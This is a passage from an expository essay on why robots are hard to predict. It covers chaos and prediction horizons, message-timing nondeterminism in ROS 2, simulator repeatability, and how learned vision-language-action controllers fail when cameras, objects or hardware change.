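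Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues from intelligence instead of computation that no person can accurately predict every decision of a machine smarter than any person. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which is a contradiction. But predicting the decisions doesn't require being as smart. Someone with the machine's program, its inputs and enough paper could work out each decision by following the instructions, without understanding any of them. This would usually take far too long to be useful, but that makes the machine unpredictable only in practice. The argument also doesn't cover robots that are not smarter than the people who make them.

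Yampolskiy grants that outcomes and statistics may remain predictable. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they expected it to try to win. It may therefore be possible to establish a property of a robot even when nobody can predict its individual actions.

The last argument comes from mechanics. Miranda and Ramos (2025) proved in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* that a point-like ball bouncing without friction between the fixed walls of a flat table can carry out any computation. The ball's position stores the data, and its bounces off specially shaped walls carry out the steps. On a suitable table, no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether the ball will ever repeat its path. Chaos limits prediction because small measurement errors grow, but this question stays undecidable even when the starting point is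 known exactly.

The result concerns an idealised table, and it does not show that mechanics alone makes a robot's motion undecidable. Some of the table's walls need infinitely many bends, ever smaller towards their ends, and the ball must start in exactly the right place. Miranda and Ramos store the data as digits of the ball's position along a line, and the stretches of the line that the walls must separate shrink quickly for data further along. If the line were a metre long, the stretches for the tenth cell to the right of the starting cell would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres wide, roughly a third of the width of a proton. If a real ball started that far out of place, its position would encode the wrong symbol and its motion would carry out a different computation.

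## Why runs that start alike can end differently

A robot that starts twice from the same mark with the same program can take two different routes. Its starting state is never exactly the same. It may stand a millimetre further to the left, or its battery may have drained a little, and its interaction with the surroundings can magnify the difference. The onboard computer adds further differences because its programs rarely run with exactly the same timing. Neither cause involves undecidability. Measuring the starting position more precisely helps a little against magnified errors but does not reduce the variation in timing.

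### How quickly a small error grows

Suppose two runs of the same deterministic model start a small distance E₀ apart. In a chaotic model, the distance between them grows exponentially on average:

E(t) = E₀ e^(λt)

λ is the Lyapunov exponent, measured per second. If it is positive, runs that start close together separate, and if it is negative, they converge. A model has as many exponents as state variables, and the largest determines how fast a typical error grows. The formula applies only to small errors. In a walled arena, the walls limit how far apart two runs can get, and once they are that far apart, knowing one run does not help predict the other.

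The prediction horizon is the time after which a small error in the known starting state has grown too large for a forecast to be useful. If E_max is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the horizon is:

t = ln(E_max / E₀) / λ

The prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so each tenfold improvement in measurement extends it by the same amount, ln(10)/λ. Behaviour beyond the horizon is unpredictable in principle because measurement precision is limited. A faster computer does not help, because it cannot make the starting measurement more precise.

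### Seven hours under an overhead camera

Nehmzow and Walker (2003) estimated λ for a real machine, the Pioneer II, a wheeled research robot. It drove around a square arena with smooth, light-coloured walls while an overhead camera recorded its position four times a second. They logged 54 minutes with a program that made the robot follow the walls, and 109 minutes with one that made it behave like an "active billiard ball", wandering and turning away from obstacles. They estimated λ at about 0.1 per second for wall following and 0.3 per second for wandering.

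These figures give the following times for an error to grow to 1 metre:

| Task | λ (per second) | Starting error 1 cm | Starting error 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall following | 0.1 | 46 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Wandering | 0.3 | 15 seconds | 23 seconds |

Measuring the wandering robot's starting position ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 8 seconds. Forecasting its position to within a metre one minute ahead would require knowing the starting position to about 15 nanometres, far less than a wavelength of visible light. The forecast horizons are rough. One computation for this robot converged to an error growth rate of 0.27 per second, which would give a horizon of 17 seconds instead of 15.

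Nehmzow and Walker then ran the wandering program for another 125 minutes with an obstacle in the middle of the arena, and for a further 136 minutes with the obstacle off centre. The exponent was again about 0.3 in both layouts. They concluded that the control program influences a robot's behaviour far more than the surroundings do. This would help engineers, who can choose the program but often not the surroundings. However, the evidence comes from three layouts of one arena, with one robot and one program, and Nehmzow and Walker acknowledged that the results needed "further consolidation".

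### Telling chaos from noise

A positive estimate of λ does not prove that a robot is chaotic. The usual way to estimate λ from a log is to find two moments when the robot was in nearly the same state and measure how quickly its later paths separate. A robot that tossed a coin at every wall would also give a positive estimate, because its paths would separate too. Nehmzow and Walker describe the wandering robot as moving "randomly", but they do not specify whether its program drew random numbers. They also expected λ for wall following to be very close to zero under ideal conditions, such as in a simulation, because following the wall keeps returning the robot to the same track. Some of the measured 0.1 therefore probably comes from noise in the sensors, the wheels or the camera.

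Measuring the starting state more precisely extends a forecast somewhat if chaos is magnifying a starting error, but it may not help at all if new errors keep arising during the run. Noise by itself usually spreads runs apart slowly. If slipping wheels shifted a robot by 1 cm in a random direction every second, and nothing magnified the shifts, the typical error would take about 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to reach 1 metre. A robot subject to both noise and chaos is much harder to predict, because each slip is a new error that then grows exponentially.

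### Chaos in a vehicle with two sensors

A mathematical proof can avoid this difficulty because a model can leave out noise. In *The bio-inspired chaotic robot*, Rañó studied Braitenberg vehicle 2b, a very simple machine with two wheels and two sensors. Each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. If the stimulus is stronger on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the stimulus.

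The vehicle's speed F at each point on the floor increases with the strength of the stimulus there. Rañó proved that if the sensors are as far apart as the wheels, the vehicle moves exactly like a frictionless particle of unit mass in a potential well V = −½F², much as a marble slides in a bowl. Such a particle is known to move regularly in simple wells, such as a parabolic one, but chaotically in some others. A deterministic controller can therefore produce chaotic motion, depending on the shape of F.

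Rañó also tested the controller on a real robot, using the free floor area seen by a laser scanner as the stimulus. In a square arena 5.3 metres wide with one square obstacle in the middle, the robot drove 27 laps, always in the same direction. With two obstacles at opposite sides, its path varied more. Rañó then shortened the scanner's range so that the robot no longer reacted to distant obstacles, and it wandered for over 30 minutes without any clear pattern. Rañó called this chaotic from how the path looked but did not measure an exponent, so noise could also explain the wandering. Evidence from real robots is generally thin. Rañó cites three earlier experimental studies that found signs of chaos in a wheeled robot's behaviour, one of them by Nehmzow and Walker.

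The laps are hard to reconcile with the idea that the program matters much more than the surroundings. Rañó's robot steers by the shape of the free space, so rearranging the obstacles noticeably changed its motion. Nehmzow and Walker's finding may be true of their wandering program but not of robots in general.

In the same equations, the vehicle's speed falls to zero at the edge of every obstacle. Rañó proved from this that the model vehicle never hits anything, even when its path is chaotic and no one can forecast it for long. The proof does not apply exactly to the real robot, which could not move arbitrarily slowly and needed an extra rule for turning near obstacles.

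### An argument against predictive theories

A decade before the Pioneer experiments, a contributor to a symposium of the AI researchers' association AAAI (1992) seems to have drawn a much more sweeping conclusion from chaos. The writer admitted that the essay was unscientific and meant it to start a debate. It made the case that robots, once built, tend to behave chaotically. On this view, robots in surroundings that nobody has engineered will magnify variations that nobody can model, so no formal theory of such robots can have strong predictive power. The writer hoped that somebody would refute this with a theory whose predictions held up in controlled experiments.

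The argument works well against any theory that promises to forecast a robot's path for long, but less well against theories in general. A chaotic robot's path can still be forecast for a short time, and 46 seconds is plenty for a robot that only needs to predict collisions in the next two. A theory can also predict things other than the path. Nehmzow and Walker predicted, but had not yet tested, that λ would again be about 0.1 for wall following and 0.3 for wandering in an arena of a different shape. If they were right, engineers would be no better at predicting where the robot would be after five minutes, but they would know in advance how long they could trust a forecast.

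### What feedback can and cannot remove

Much of a controller's job is to stop errors growing. Feedback control compares where the robot is with where it should be, and acts to reduce the difference. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, gives the definition of a strong form of success, called global exponential stability:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ m e^(−α(t − t₀)) ‖x(t₀)‖

Here x is the error, t₀ is the starting time, and m and α are positive constants. The exponent is now negative, so errors shrink. If m = 1 and α = 0.3 per second, a robot that starts 1 metre off its course is within 1 cm of it after about 15 seconds. This is the reverse of the calculation for the wandering robot.

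Robots need not be sensitive to starting conditions. An engineer can usually design a lane-keeping robot so that small sideways errors die away. Wind and uneven ground keep adding new errors, but these can stay within a narrow band. However, feedback cannot bring a robot back from every state. El Mabsout's example is a Segway-like machine, which cannot recover from some tilts whatever its motors do.

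Feedback also needs a target. A lane provides one for the robot's sideways position, but not for whether to overtake. Suppose a robot passes a pedestrian if the measured gap is at least 1 metre and waits otherwise. It passes at 101 cm and waits at 99 cm, so a 2 cm difference produces two quite different runs in a single step, without any chaos. Feedback can then hold the robot steadily to either course, but it does not bring the two runs back together.

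Engineers can also try to design the robot's body and controller so that errors shrink faster. Fadini and Coros calculated Lyapunov exponents in a simulator and adjusted the design to lower them in *Enhancing Robotic System Robustness via Lyapunov Exponent-Based Optimization* (2024). For a two-jointed arm, the optimization shortened the outer link from 1 metre to 10 cm and increased the damping in both joints more than fourfold. The sum of the exponents fell from −0.0025 to −0.013, and from 100 random starting states the new arm moved to its target more steadily than the old one. For a crawling four-legged robot, the fall was proportionally smaller, from −0.56 to −0.61.

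The sum of the exponents is a questionable measure if the aim is a longer prediction horizon. It shows whether a small cloud of starting states shrinks in volume, but a cloud can shrink in volume while getting longer. With exponents of 0.3 and −1.0 per second, the sum is −0.7, which seems reassuring, yet after ten seconds a cloud 1 mm square would be about 20 mm long and less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide. The largest exponent is more useful to an engineer worried about prediction. Fadini and Coros also worked entirely in simulation.

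### When "stop" and "move" change places

A robot's controller usually consists of several programs that run at once and send each other messages. Many robots use a software framework called Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) for this. Messages sent by different programs at nearly the same time can arrive in either order, depending on what else the processor and the network are doing.

Consider a delivery robot in which a planner sends speed commands to the motor program and a separate people detector can send it a "stop" command. The motor program obeys whichever command arrived last. Someone steps out 2 metres ahead, and the two programs send their commands within a millisecond of each other:

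- If "move at 1 metre per second" arrives before "stop", the robot halts.
- If "stop" arrives before "move", the second command replaces the first. The robot drives on and reaches the person two seconds later, unless another "stop" arrives in time.

Every program here is deterministic, and the camera may have delivered identical images in both cases. A millisecond's difference in timing determined in one step whether the robot stopped or drove on, so no Lyapunov exponent describes the divergence. The simplest remedy is to make the motor program hold "stop" until it receives a separate release command. The engineer still cannot predict which message will arrive first, but the robot then ends up standing still in either order.

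Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* that Bateni and colleagues found a similar problem in Autoware.Auto, a real driving system built on ROS 2. If the car is meant to stop and then reverse, but processes "reverse" before it has stopped, it may try to reverse at high speed. Messages giving the car's speed could also fail to match its planned direction.

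Teper and colleagues trace such variation to ROS 2's dependence on physical time. The order in which a program handles messages depends on when they arrive, and when data travels by two routes, either route can deliver it first. Two timers with the same period keep the offset they had when the programs started, so a small delay at start-up can change the programs' relative timing for the rest of the run.

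The effect can be less obvious than a lost "stop". In *One Behavior, Out of Order*, Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the objects a detector has most recently found in camera images. In one run the detector is slightly slow, so the planner uses the second image instead of the third. If the older image leads to a fault, the fault may not recur when a developer repeats the test.

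### Late commands, rounding and random choices

The timing of a command can vary even when all the messages are in the right order. Modern robot computers run many tasks on shared processors and memory, and El Mabsout describes how one task can delay another so long that the second misses its deadline. In CleanFlight, a standard program for controlling small drones, researchers found that how often the control loop ran varied significantly. When they replaced the scheduler, which decides when each task runs, the drone responded up to 60 per cent faster in some situations.

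Chaos also amplifies the effect of late commands. If a robot travelling at 2 metres per second starts a turn 10 milliseconds late, it starts the turn 2 cm further along. With λ at 0.3 per second, that 2 cm difference grows to 1 metre in about 13 seconds.

Computers store most fractions as rounded "floating-point" numbers, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ by about 10⁻¹⁶. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, call it a common misconception that rounding makes a program nondeterministic. The same program on the same hardware, with the same settings and order of operations, makes the same rounding errors every time. Results vary when something changes the order, as can happen when a graphics processor divides a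 calculation among many cores or a compiler rearranges it to run faster. A difference of 10⁻¹⁶ is harmless in most programs, but in a chaotic simulation with λ = 0.3 per second and positions in metres, it would grow to a metre in about two minutes.

Some controllers are random by design. El Mabsout notes that several popular methods of learning by trial and reward train a stochastic controller, which gives each possible action a probability and draws one. Suppose such a robot turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1 at each junction. Two runs make the same choice at one junction with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but at ten junctions in a row with probability of only about 0.14, even if the robot senses the same things at each junction. Engineers can remove this variation by making the robot always take the most probable action, or by fixing the seed of the random-number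 generator. Fixing the seed is not always enough, because if two programs draw from the same generator, the order in which they run determines which program gets which number.

### The same simulated crossing, a thousand times

Runs should be easiest to repeat in simulation, where there is no wind and no battery to drain. Chance and colleagues tested this with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They scripted vehicles and pedestrians to follow fixed routes around a T-junction, with and without collisions, and repeated each scene 1,000 times. They also ran other software alongside the simulator to vary the load on the processors.

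They wanted positions to repeat to within 1 cm, which they judged precise enough to check rules such as minimum distances. Their measure was the standard deviation of a vehicle's or pedestrian's position across repeats, at the worst moment of the scene:

| Scene | All results | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
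| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | under a billionth of a centimetre |
| Pedestrians only | under a billionth of a centimetre | under a billionth of a centimetre |

Collisions and heavy load were the main causes of variation between runs. In one scene, a car that had no part in the collision also began to vary about five seconds later, so an engineer can't ignore the vehicles that crashed and trust the rest. Giving the simulator priority over other software reduced the variation at 75 per cent load but didn't remove it. This suggests that the way the processor schedules tasks is part of the cause, though Chance and colleagues offered that as a hypothesis.

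They recommend ending each test at the first collision and keeping the load at or below 75 per cent. Ending the test there is sensible for finding out whether the car crashes, but it discards the part of the run needed to judge how badly a pedestrian would be hurt. The results are for CARLA version 0.9.6 on one computer, and other versions and machines may do better or worse.

Rare variation is also easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm, so someone who stopped after 100 repeats would probably have seen nothing wrong. The choice of computer can also hide variation. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) used ordinary ROS 2 to run a program that works out a vehicle's movements from laser scans. They gave it the same recorded drive 100 times on each of several processors. On one desktop processor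 the error was the same every time, so a developer who had only that machine could easily have concluded that the software was repeatable. On two server processors the error varied considerably, and a small ARM processor was too slow to keep track of the vehicle at all.

### Making execution repeatable

Sagmeister and colleagues' remedy is a tool that puts all the programs into one process and runs them one at a time. Simulated time does not advance until every program that is ready has finished, so a slow processor makes the simulation take longer without changing what happens in it. To test the tool, they wrote a set of programs whose final state depended on the exact order and timing of every step, and added random pauses of up to 20 milliseconds. All 600 runs, 100 on each of six processors, ended in the same state. They say that this is an empirical result, not a proof, and that they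 designed the tool for simulation and debugging, not for robots in service.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under their scheme, an application has only one behaviour for given inputs, whatever the processor. Each program reads its inputs at a fixed moment and writes its outputs after a fixed delay, even if it finishes computing early or has nothing to send. The idea comes from AUTOSAR, a standard for car software. These moments do not depend on how long anything takes to compute, so if every step up to some moment has the same outputs in every run, the next steps have the same inputs and therefore the same outputs. The proof assumes that each program's outputs depend only on its inputs, its stored state and the scheduled time, which rules out a program that draws unseeded random numbers.

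Teper and colleagues instead use a coordination language called Lingua Franca. It attaches a logical time to every event, and programs handle events in the order of these times, with a fixed order for ties. Their tool converts existing ROS 2 applications without changing the code. They tested it on a 24-program benchmark modelled on driving software, with twenty one-minute runs of each configuration. The order of steps varied in ordinary ROS 2 but stayed the same in the converted version. The tool cannot convert some designs, including any in which several programs send messages on the same channel. The delivery robot would have to be redesigned first, because its planner and people detector both command the motors.

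Huang and colleagues' scheme allows several senders and settles ties by a fixed ranking of the programs. That would make the delivery robot's behaviour repeatable, but not necessarily safe. If the ranking always puts "move" after "stop", the robot will drive on every time. Repeatability still helps the developers, who can find the fault in one test instead of hoping that it recurs.

Guaranteeing the order of messages can also delay the response of a robot in service. Teper and colleagues explain that a program that must stay consistent with the rest of the system has to wait for messages in transit, so a slow network can hold it up. A program that acts on whatever has arrived stays responsive but gives up the fixed order. They suggest setting the logical delay to the longest delay observed, or setting it lower and adding special handling for late messages. A robot about to hit someone should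 probably not wait for messages, which is one reason to build its emergency stop so that their order doesn't matter.

### Where determinism runs out

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worked on Lingua Franca, has long argued that much of this variation is a design choice. In *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems* (2021), Lohstroh, Menard, Lee and colleagues point out that programs exchanging messages without constraints can behave in unintended ways and are harder to test rigorously. According to *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026), Lee's forthcoming book argues that nondeterminism comes from how people choose to model computation and is not an inevitable result of running programs concurrently. The results from Huang, Teper and their colleagues support this, at least for programs that meet their conditions.

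*The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* observes that engineers have very successful deterministic models of software and of physics, but that combining them does not preserve determinism. In the delivery robot, for example, an ordinary program specifies what the motor command will be but not when it will take effect, and the robot's motion depends on that timing. Specifying the timing as well removes this source of unpredictability, and the same paper describes two projects that show it is practical to do so.

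Even then, the physics may not determine the outcome. Lee showed that nondeterminism is unavoidable in any set of models rich enough to include Newton's laws. For example, if two balls moving along a line hit a third from opposite sides at the same instant, conservation of momentum and energy give only two equations for three unknown final speeds, so these laws alone do not fix the result. A simulator that handles the collisions one at a time will produce an answer, but the answer can depend on the order. Simulating a walking robot that lands on two feet at once involves a similar choice of order.

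Lee holds that only models are deterministic, not physical systems themselves. This limits what repeatable execution can offer in practice. If a delivery robot runs under Huang and colleagues' scheme and logs all its inputs on the street, a developer can replay the log and see the same fault as often as necessary. But when the robot goes down the same street the next day, the light, the people and the grip of its wheels will differ slightly, so it will produce a different log.

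## How robots with learned controllers fail in unfamiliar conditions

A delivery robot receives slightly different sensor readings each time it goes down the same street. If programmers wrote its controller, they can at least trace how it will respond to readings it has never received. A controller learned from data has no written rules to trace, and its response to new readings depends on how a very large formula extends beyond the examples it was trained on. Many simulated robot arms with learned controllers succeed in more than 95 per cent of trials in familiar conditions, but fail in most trials after somebody moves a camera or changes the arm's starting position.

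### Fitting a controller to data

A learned controller is usually a neural network, a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The controller turns a sensor reading y into an action u = π_θ(y), where θ stands for all the parameters. Training means finding a good θ.

In imitation learning, people operate the robot by remote control while a computer records each sensor reading yᵢ and the action uᵢ that the person chose. Training then adjusts θ to make the network's actions match the person's. With N recorded pairs, a common measure of the mismatch is:

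(1/N) Σ ‖π_θ(yᵢ) − uᵢ‖²

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and reward instead of from demonstrations. Engineers write a formula that gives the robot a reward r after each step, and training adjusts θ to increase the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. El Mabsout notes that it is hard to express the desired behaviour as a reward, and that controllers trained on the same reward can behave very differently. Robots usually practise in a simulator because random trials on a real machine are slow and dangerous, but what works in the simulator may fail on the real robot.

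*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) contrasts machine learning with conventional programming, in which a programmer explicitly writes the instructions for solving a problem. A neural network has no such instructions to trace back to requirements, because a huge number of parameters jointly produce every action. Demonstrations give the robot examples of correct behaviour and a reward scores its actions, but neither specifies what it should do in a situation the designers did not foresee.

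### Two controllers that pass the same test

Suppose a cup stands within half a centimetre of a mark on the table, 30 cm in front of the robot, in every demonstration, and the gripper can tolerate an error of 1 cm. Controller A locates the cup in the camera image and reaches for it. Controller B does not use the image and always reaches 30 cm forward. Both pick up the cup in every test that places it as the demonstrations did. If somebody moves the cup 10 cm, A still picks it up and B misses. Training on these demonstrations could produce either controller.

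B is an example of overfitting, which means fitting features of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Engineers usually guard against this by testing on examples they kept out of training, but that works only if the robot later meets cases from the same source as the test examples. Fernández Llorca and colleagues write that learned systems often perform poorly when conditions in use differ even slightly from those in training. For example, programs that recognise objects can fail when the lighting, viewpoint or background is new.

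Collecting an example of every combination of conditions is not feasible, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. With ten conditions, such as the cup's position, the light and the camera's height, and five levels of each, there are 5¹⁰ or about 9.8 million combinations. Demonstrating one a minute would take more than 18 years without a break. A network doesn't need an example of every combination, since it can often respond sensibly to ones it wasn't trained on, but engineers cannot tell beforehand which ones it will handle badly.

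The output can also change abruptly when the input changes slightly. A robot that may go left or right round an obstacle has to switch from one to the other at some point, just as the robot in the earlier example waited for a pedestrian at 99 cm and passed at 101 cm. An engineer chose that threshold and can look it up, but a learned controller's threshold comes from training, and people usually discover which camera images make the robot switch only when it does so.

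### How one wrong action leads to more

A robot trained to imitate people has a further difficulty, because its actions determine what it senses next. People demonstrating how to drive down a corridor stay near the middle, so their recordings contain few examples of steering away from a wall. If the robot drifts towards the wall, its camera shows a view that is rare in the demonstrations, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take it closer still.

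In a simple model, the controller chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step while the robot is in familiar states, and the task takes T steps. If the robot recovers at once from every mistake, the expected number of wrong steps is εT. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and every later action is wrong too. Step k is then wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the expected number of wrong steps is roughly εT²/2, as long as εT is small.

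With ε = 0.001 and a task of 400 steps (20 seconds at 20 actions per second), the robot that always recovers makes 0.4 wrong steps on average, while the robot that never recovers makes about 70. Doubling the task length raises these averages to 0.8 and about 250. Real robots fall between these extremes. Demonstrators can help by deliberately starting from bad positions. Learning by trial and reward also helps, because the robot experiences the results of its own mistakes, at least those that the simulator reproduces.

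In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 learned controllers in simulation. On tasks with many stages, the best controller completed the whole task in fewer than 15 per cent of its attempts, though it often completed some of the stages. The researchers suggest that small errors accumulate and make later stages fail.

### Robots that take instructions in words

Many recent learned controllers are vision-language-action models. Developers typically start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. The model receives images from one or more cameras and an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket". It outputs a short sequence of movements for the arm and gripper. The robot carries out some or all of these before the model processes new images, so the robot may respond late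 if somebody moves the soup.

Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks for a simulated arm. Many models now succeed in well over 90 per cent of trials. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for changes in the objects' starting positions that are too small for a person to see. A controller like B could therefore score very well.

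Zhou and colleagues tested three robot-control models, with 50 trials per task, while varying the objects' appearance and position, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings. Success fell from over 90 per cent to nearly zero when they moved objects or made small changes to the task. Two of the models, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while the newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still went to its usual place and tried to grasp the missing bottle. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements.

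They concluded that the models had mostly memorised movements and scenes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), by some of the same researchers, states more cautiously that such failures do not by themselves establish memorisation. The original summary also slightly overstates the failure by giving the new success rate as 0.0 per cent, since π0.5 still achieved 38 per cent on one group of tasks with moved objects.

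### Moving the camera and the arm

Fei, Wang and colleagues (*LIBERO-Plus*, 2025) built a test of 10,030 altered tasks by changing one kind of condition at a time. For example, they moved the camera up to twice as far away, moved it round the scene, or tilted it by 2 to 10 degrees. Wang, Rao and colleagues (*IndustrialVLA-Bench*, 2026) ran six newer models, including π0.5, on the same test. The table gives success rates in per cent. The "retrained" column shows results for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, after Fei and colleagues trained it further on more than 20,000 demonstrations in varied conditions.

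| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.6 | – | 96.5 |
| Camera | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 70.6 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 75.1 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 86.0 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 96.8 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 95.8 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 86.5 |

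Changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most. Both alter how a position in the image relates to the movement that reaches it, whereas a new tablecloth does not. Learning by trial and reward did not solve the problem either. In an initial set of trials, RIPT-VLA, a model trained partly this way, scored 58.3 per cent with a changed camera and 36.7 per cent with a changed starting pose, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT.

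The fairly good results for reworded instructions are misleading. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object. Rewording made little difference because the instruction had little influence on what the arm did. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, the six newer models scored between 51 and 82 per cent on paraphrased instructions.

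On the standard LIBERO test, those six models scored within 1.6 percentage points of each other. When the test was changed in ways other than wording, they scored between 71 and 85 per cent, and the model with the best standard score came fifth. A buyer could therefore learn almost nothing from the standard scores alone about which robot copes best when the camera moves.

Learned controllers do worse when several conditions change at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each pair of changes and found that it did worse than it would if the two changes caused failures independently. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a larger effect, in which OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6 per cent under one change, 94.2 under another and 12.5 under both, whereas independent failures would give about 66 per cent. But five quite different models all scored between 9 and 13 per cent on that pair. The test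 had eight tasks, so these scores are close to what a model would get by always completing one task and failing the rest. The combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any controller.

The same study also tested changes made after the robot had started moving, such as relocating an object or blocking the robot's path. Across 17 models, these changes reduced the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Processing new images more often did not reliably help. In a test with five of the models, the success rate rose from 21.6 to 24.1 per cent when the arm carried out only half of each planned sequence before the model processed new images, but fell to 19.2 per cent when the arm carried out only an eighth.

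### A worn gripper and a bumped camera

A robot can also face unfamiliar conditions when its own hardware changes. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept every LIBERO task the same and changed only the simulated hardware. They twisted camera mounts, wore down gripper pads, made the motors respond too strongly or too weakly, and ran the control loop at the wrong rate, each at five levels of severity. The average success rate across eight models fell from 93.2 per cent with no fault to 91.4 per cent at the mildest level (a camera twisted by 2 degrees, for example), 76.7 per cent at the middle level and 50.9 per cent at the harshest.

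In one test, Cui and colleagues rotated the directions in which the arm carried out its commands, as happens when the calibration between camera and arm is off. The average score of OpenVLA-OFT, whose commands have the form "move this much from here", fell from 96.6 to 67.3 per cent. The score of X-VLA, whose commands give the position to reach, fell only from 97.6 to 96.8 per cent. Cui and colleagues suggest that an arm with a fixed target can keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in relative movements can accumulate. Engineers can therefore contain some mistakes through their choice of command format, although X-VLA did very badly when the camera moved.

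### Whether real robots show the same effect

All the figures so far come from simulators, which allow thousands of trials but simplify touch, friction and light. Camera position affects real robots too, though the effect depends on the task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a real robot had to put headphones on a stand with its camera in positions not used in training. It succeeded in 5 of 30 trials after ordinary training with several camera views, and in 14 of 30 after training with the researchers' improved method. In a task with a laptop lid, which needs less precise alignment, the robot trained with the improved method succeeded in all 30 trials.

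Chen and colleagues tested ten controllers on real arms in 18 tasks, such as inserting a charger or hanging up mugs, with ten trials of each task. The best controller, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its trials. Experts who operated the same arms by remote control succeeded every time, so the arms were capable of the work. The researchers kept the lighting and layout standard, so this result mostly shows that the tasks were hard for the controllers. In simulation, π0.5's score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, fell from 20.9 out of 100 in standard scenes to 5.8 in randomised ones.

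There is some evidence that comparisons made in simulation hold for real machines. *RoboLab* (2026) ranked four models in simulation and got the same order as a separate programme of real-world tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of four models would match one time in 24. It also supports only the ranking, since a model that scores 70 per cent in a simulator may score much less in a real kitchen.

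### The case for broader training

Hand-written rules also fail in unfamiliar conditions. A factory arm that replays a fixed path will miss a part that is 10 cm out of place, just as controller B misses the cup. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that fixed rules can generalise badly when they are poorly specified or designed. Supporters of learning can argue that narrow training should be remedied by training on a broader range of conditions, which lets a robot cope with variety that nobody could write down as rules.

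LiYuan (2026), in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, describes a demonstration in which researchers taught a robot running the model GEN-1.5 to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it. A programmer would be unlikely to have written a rule for this, but one demonstration does not show how often the robot would succeed.

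Controlled tests give better evidence. As the table shows, varied training raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with a changed camera from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 further on eight tasks under varied conditions, with only ten demonstrations per task, and then tested it on other tasks. π0.5's average success rate under the same kinds of change rose from 47.9 to 70.1 per cent, and its success rate with an obstacle in the arm's path rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent.

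Newer designs do better still, at least on the changes they were built for:

- *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent on the whole LIBERO-Plus test, against 98.2 per cent in unchanged conditions.
- In *M-WAM* (2026), raising the camera by 5 cm cost the new model 6.6 points and earlier models between 39 and 57.
- *VersaCamVLA* (2026) lost 0.8 points with unfamiliar camera positions, where π0.5 lost 16.

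The models' own developers produced these figures, all in simulation, and two of the three results concern cameras alone.

The benefit of broad training seems largely limited to the kinds of variation it included. Cui and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT before and after its training on the LIBERO-Plus variations. Success with a twisted camera rose from 70.1 to 86.7 per cent. With the miscalibrated arm, a fault that the camera images don't show, it went from 67.3 to 66.3 per cent. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* applied its own 22 kinds of change to OpenVLA-OFT with and without the varied training, and the average success rates were 59.2 and 59.3 per cent.

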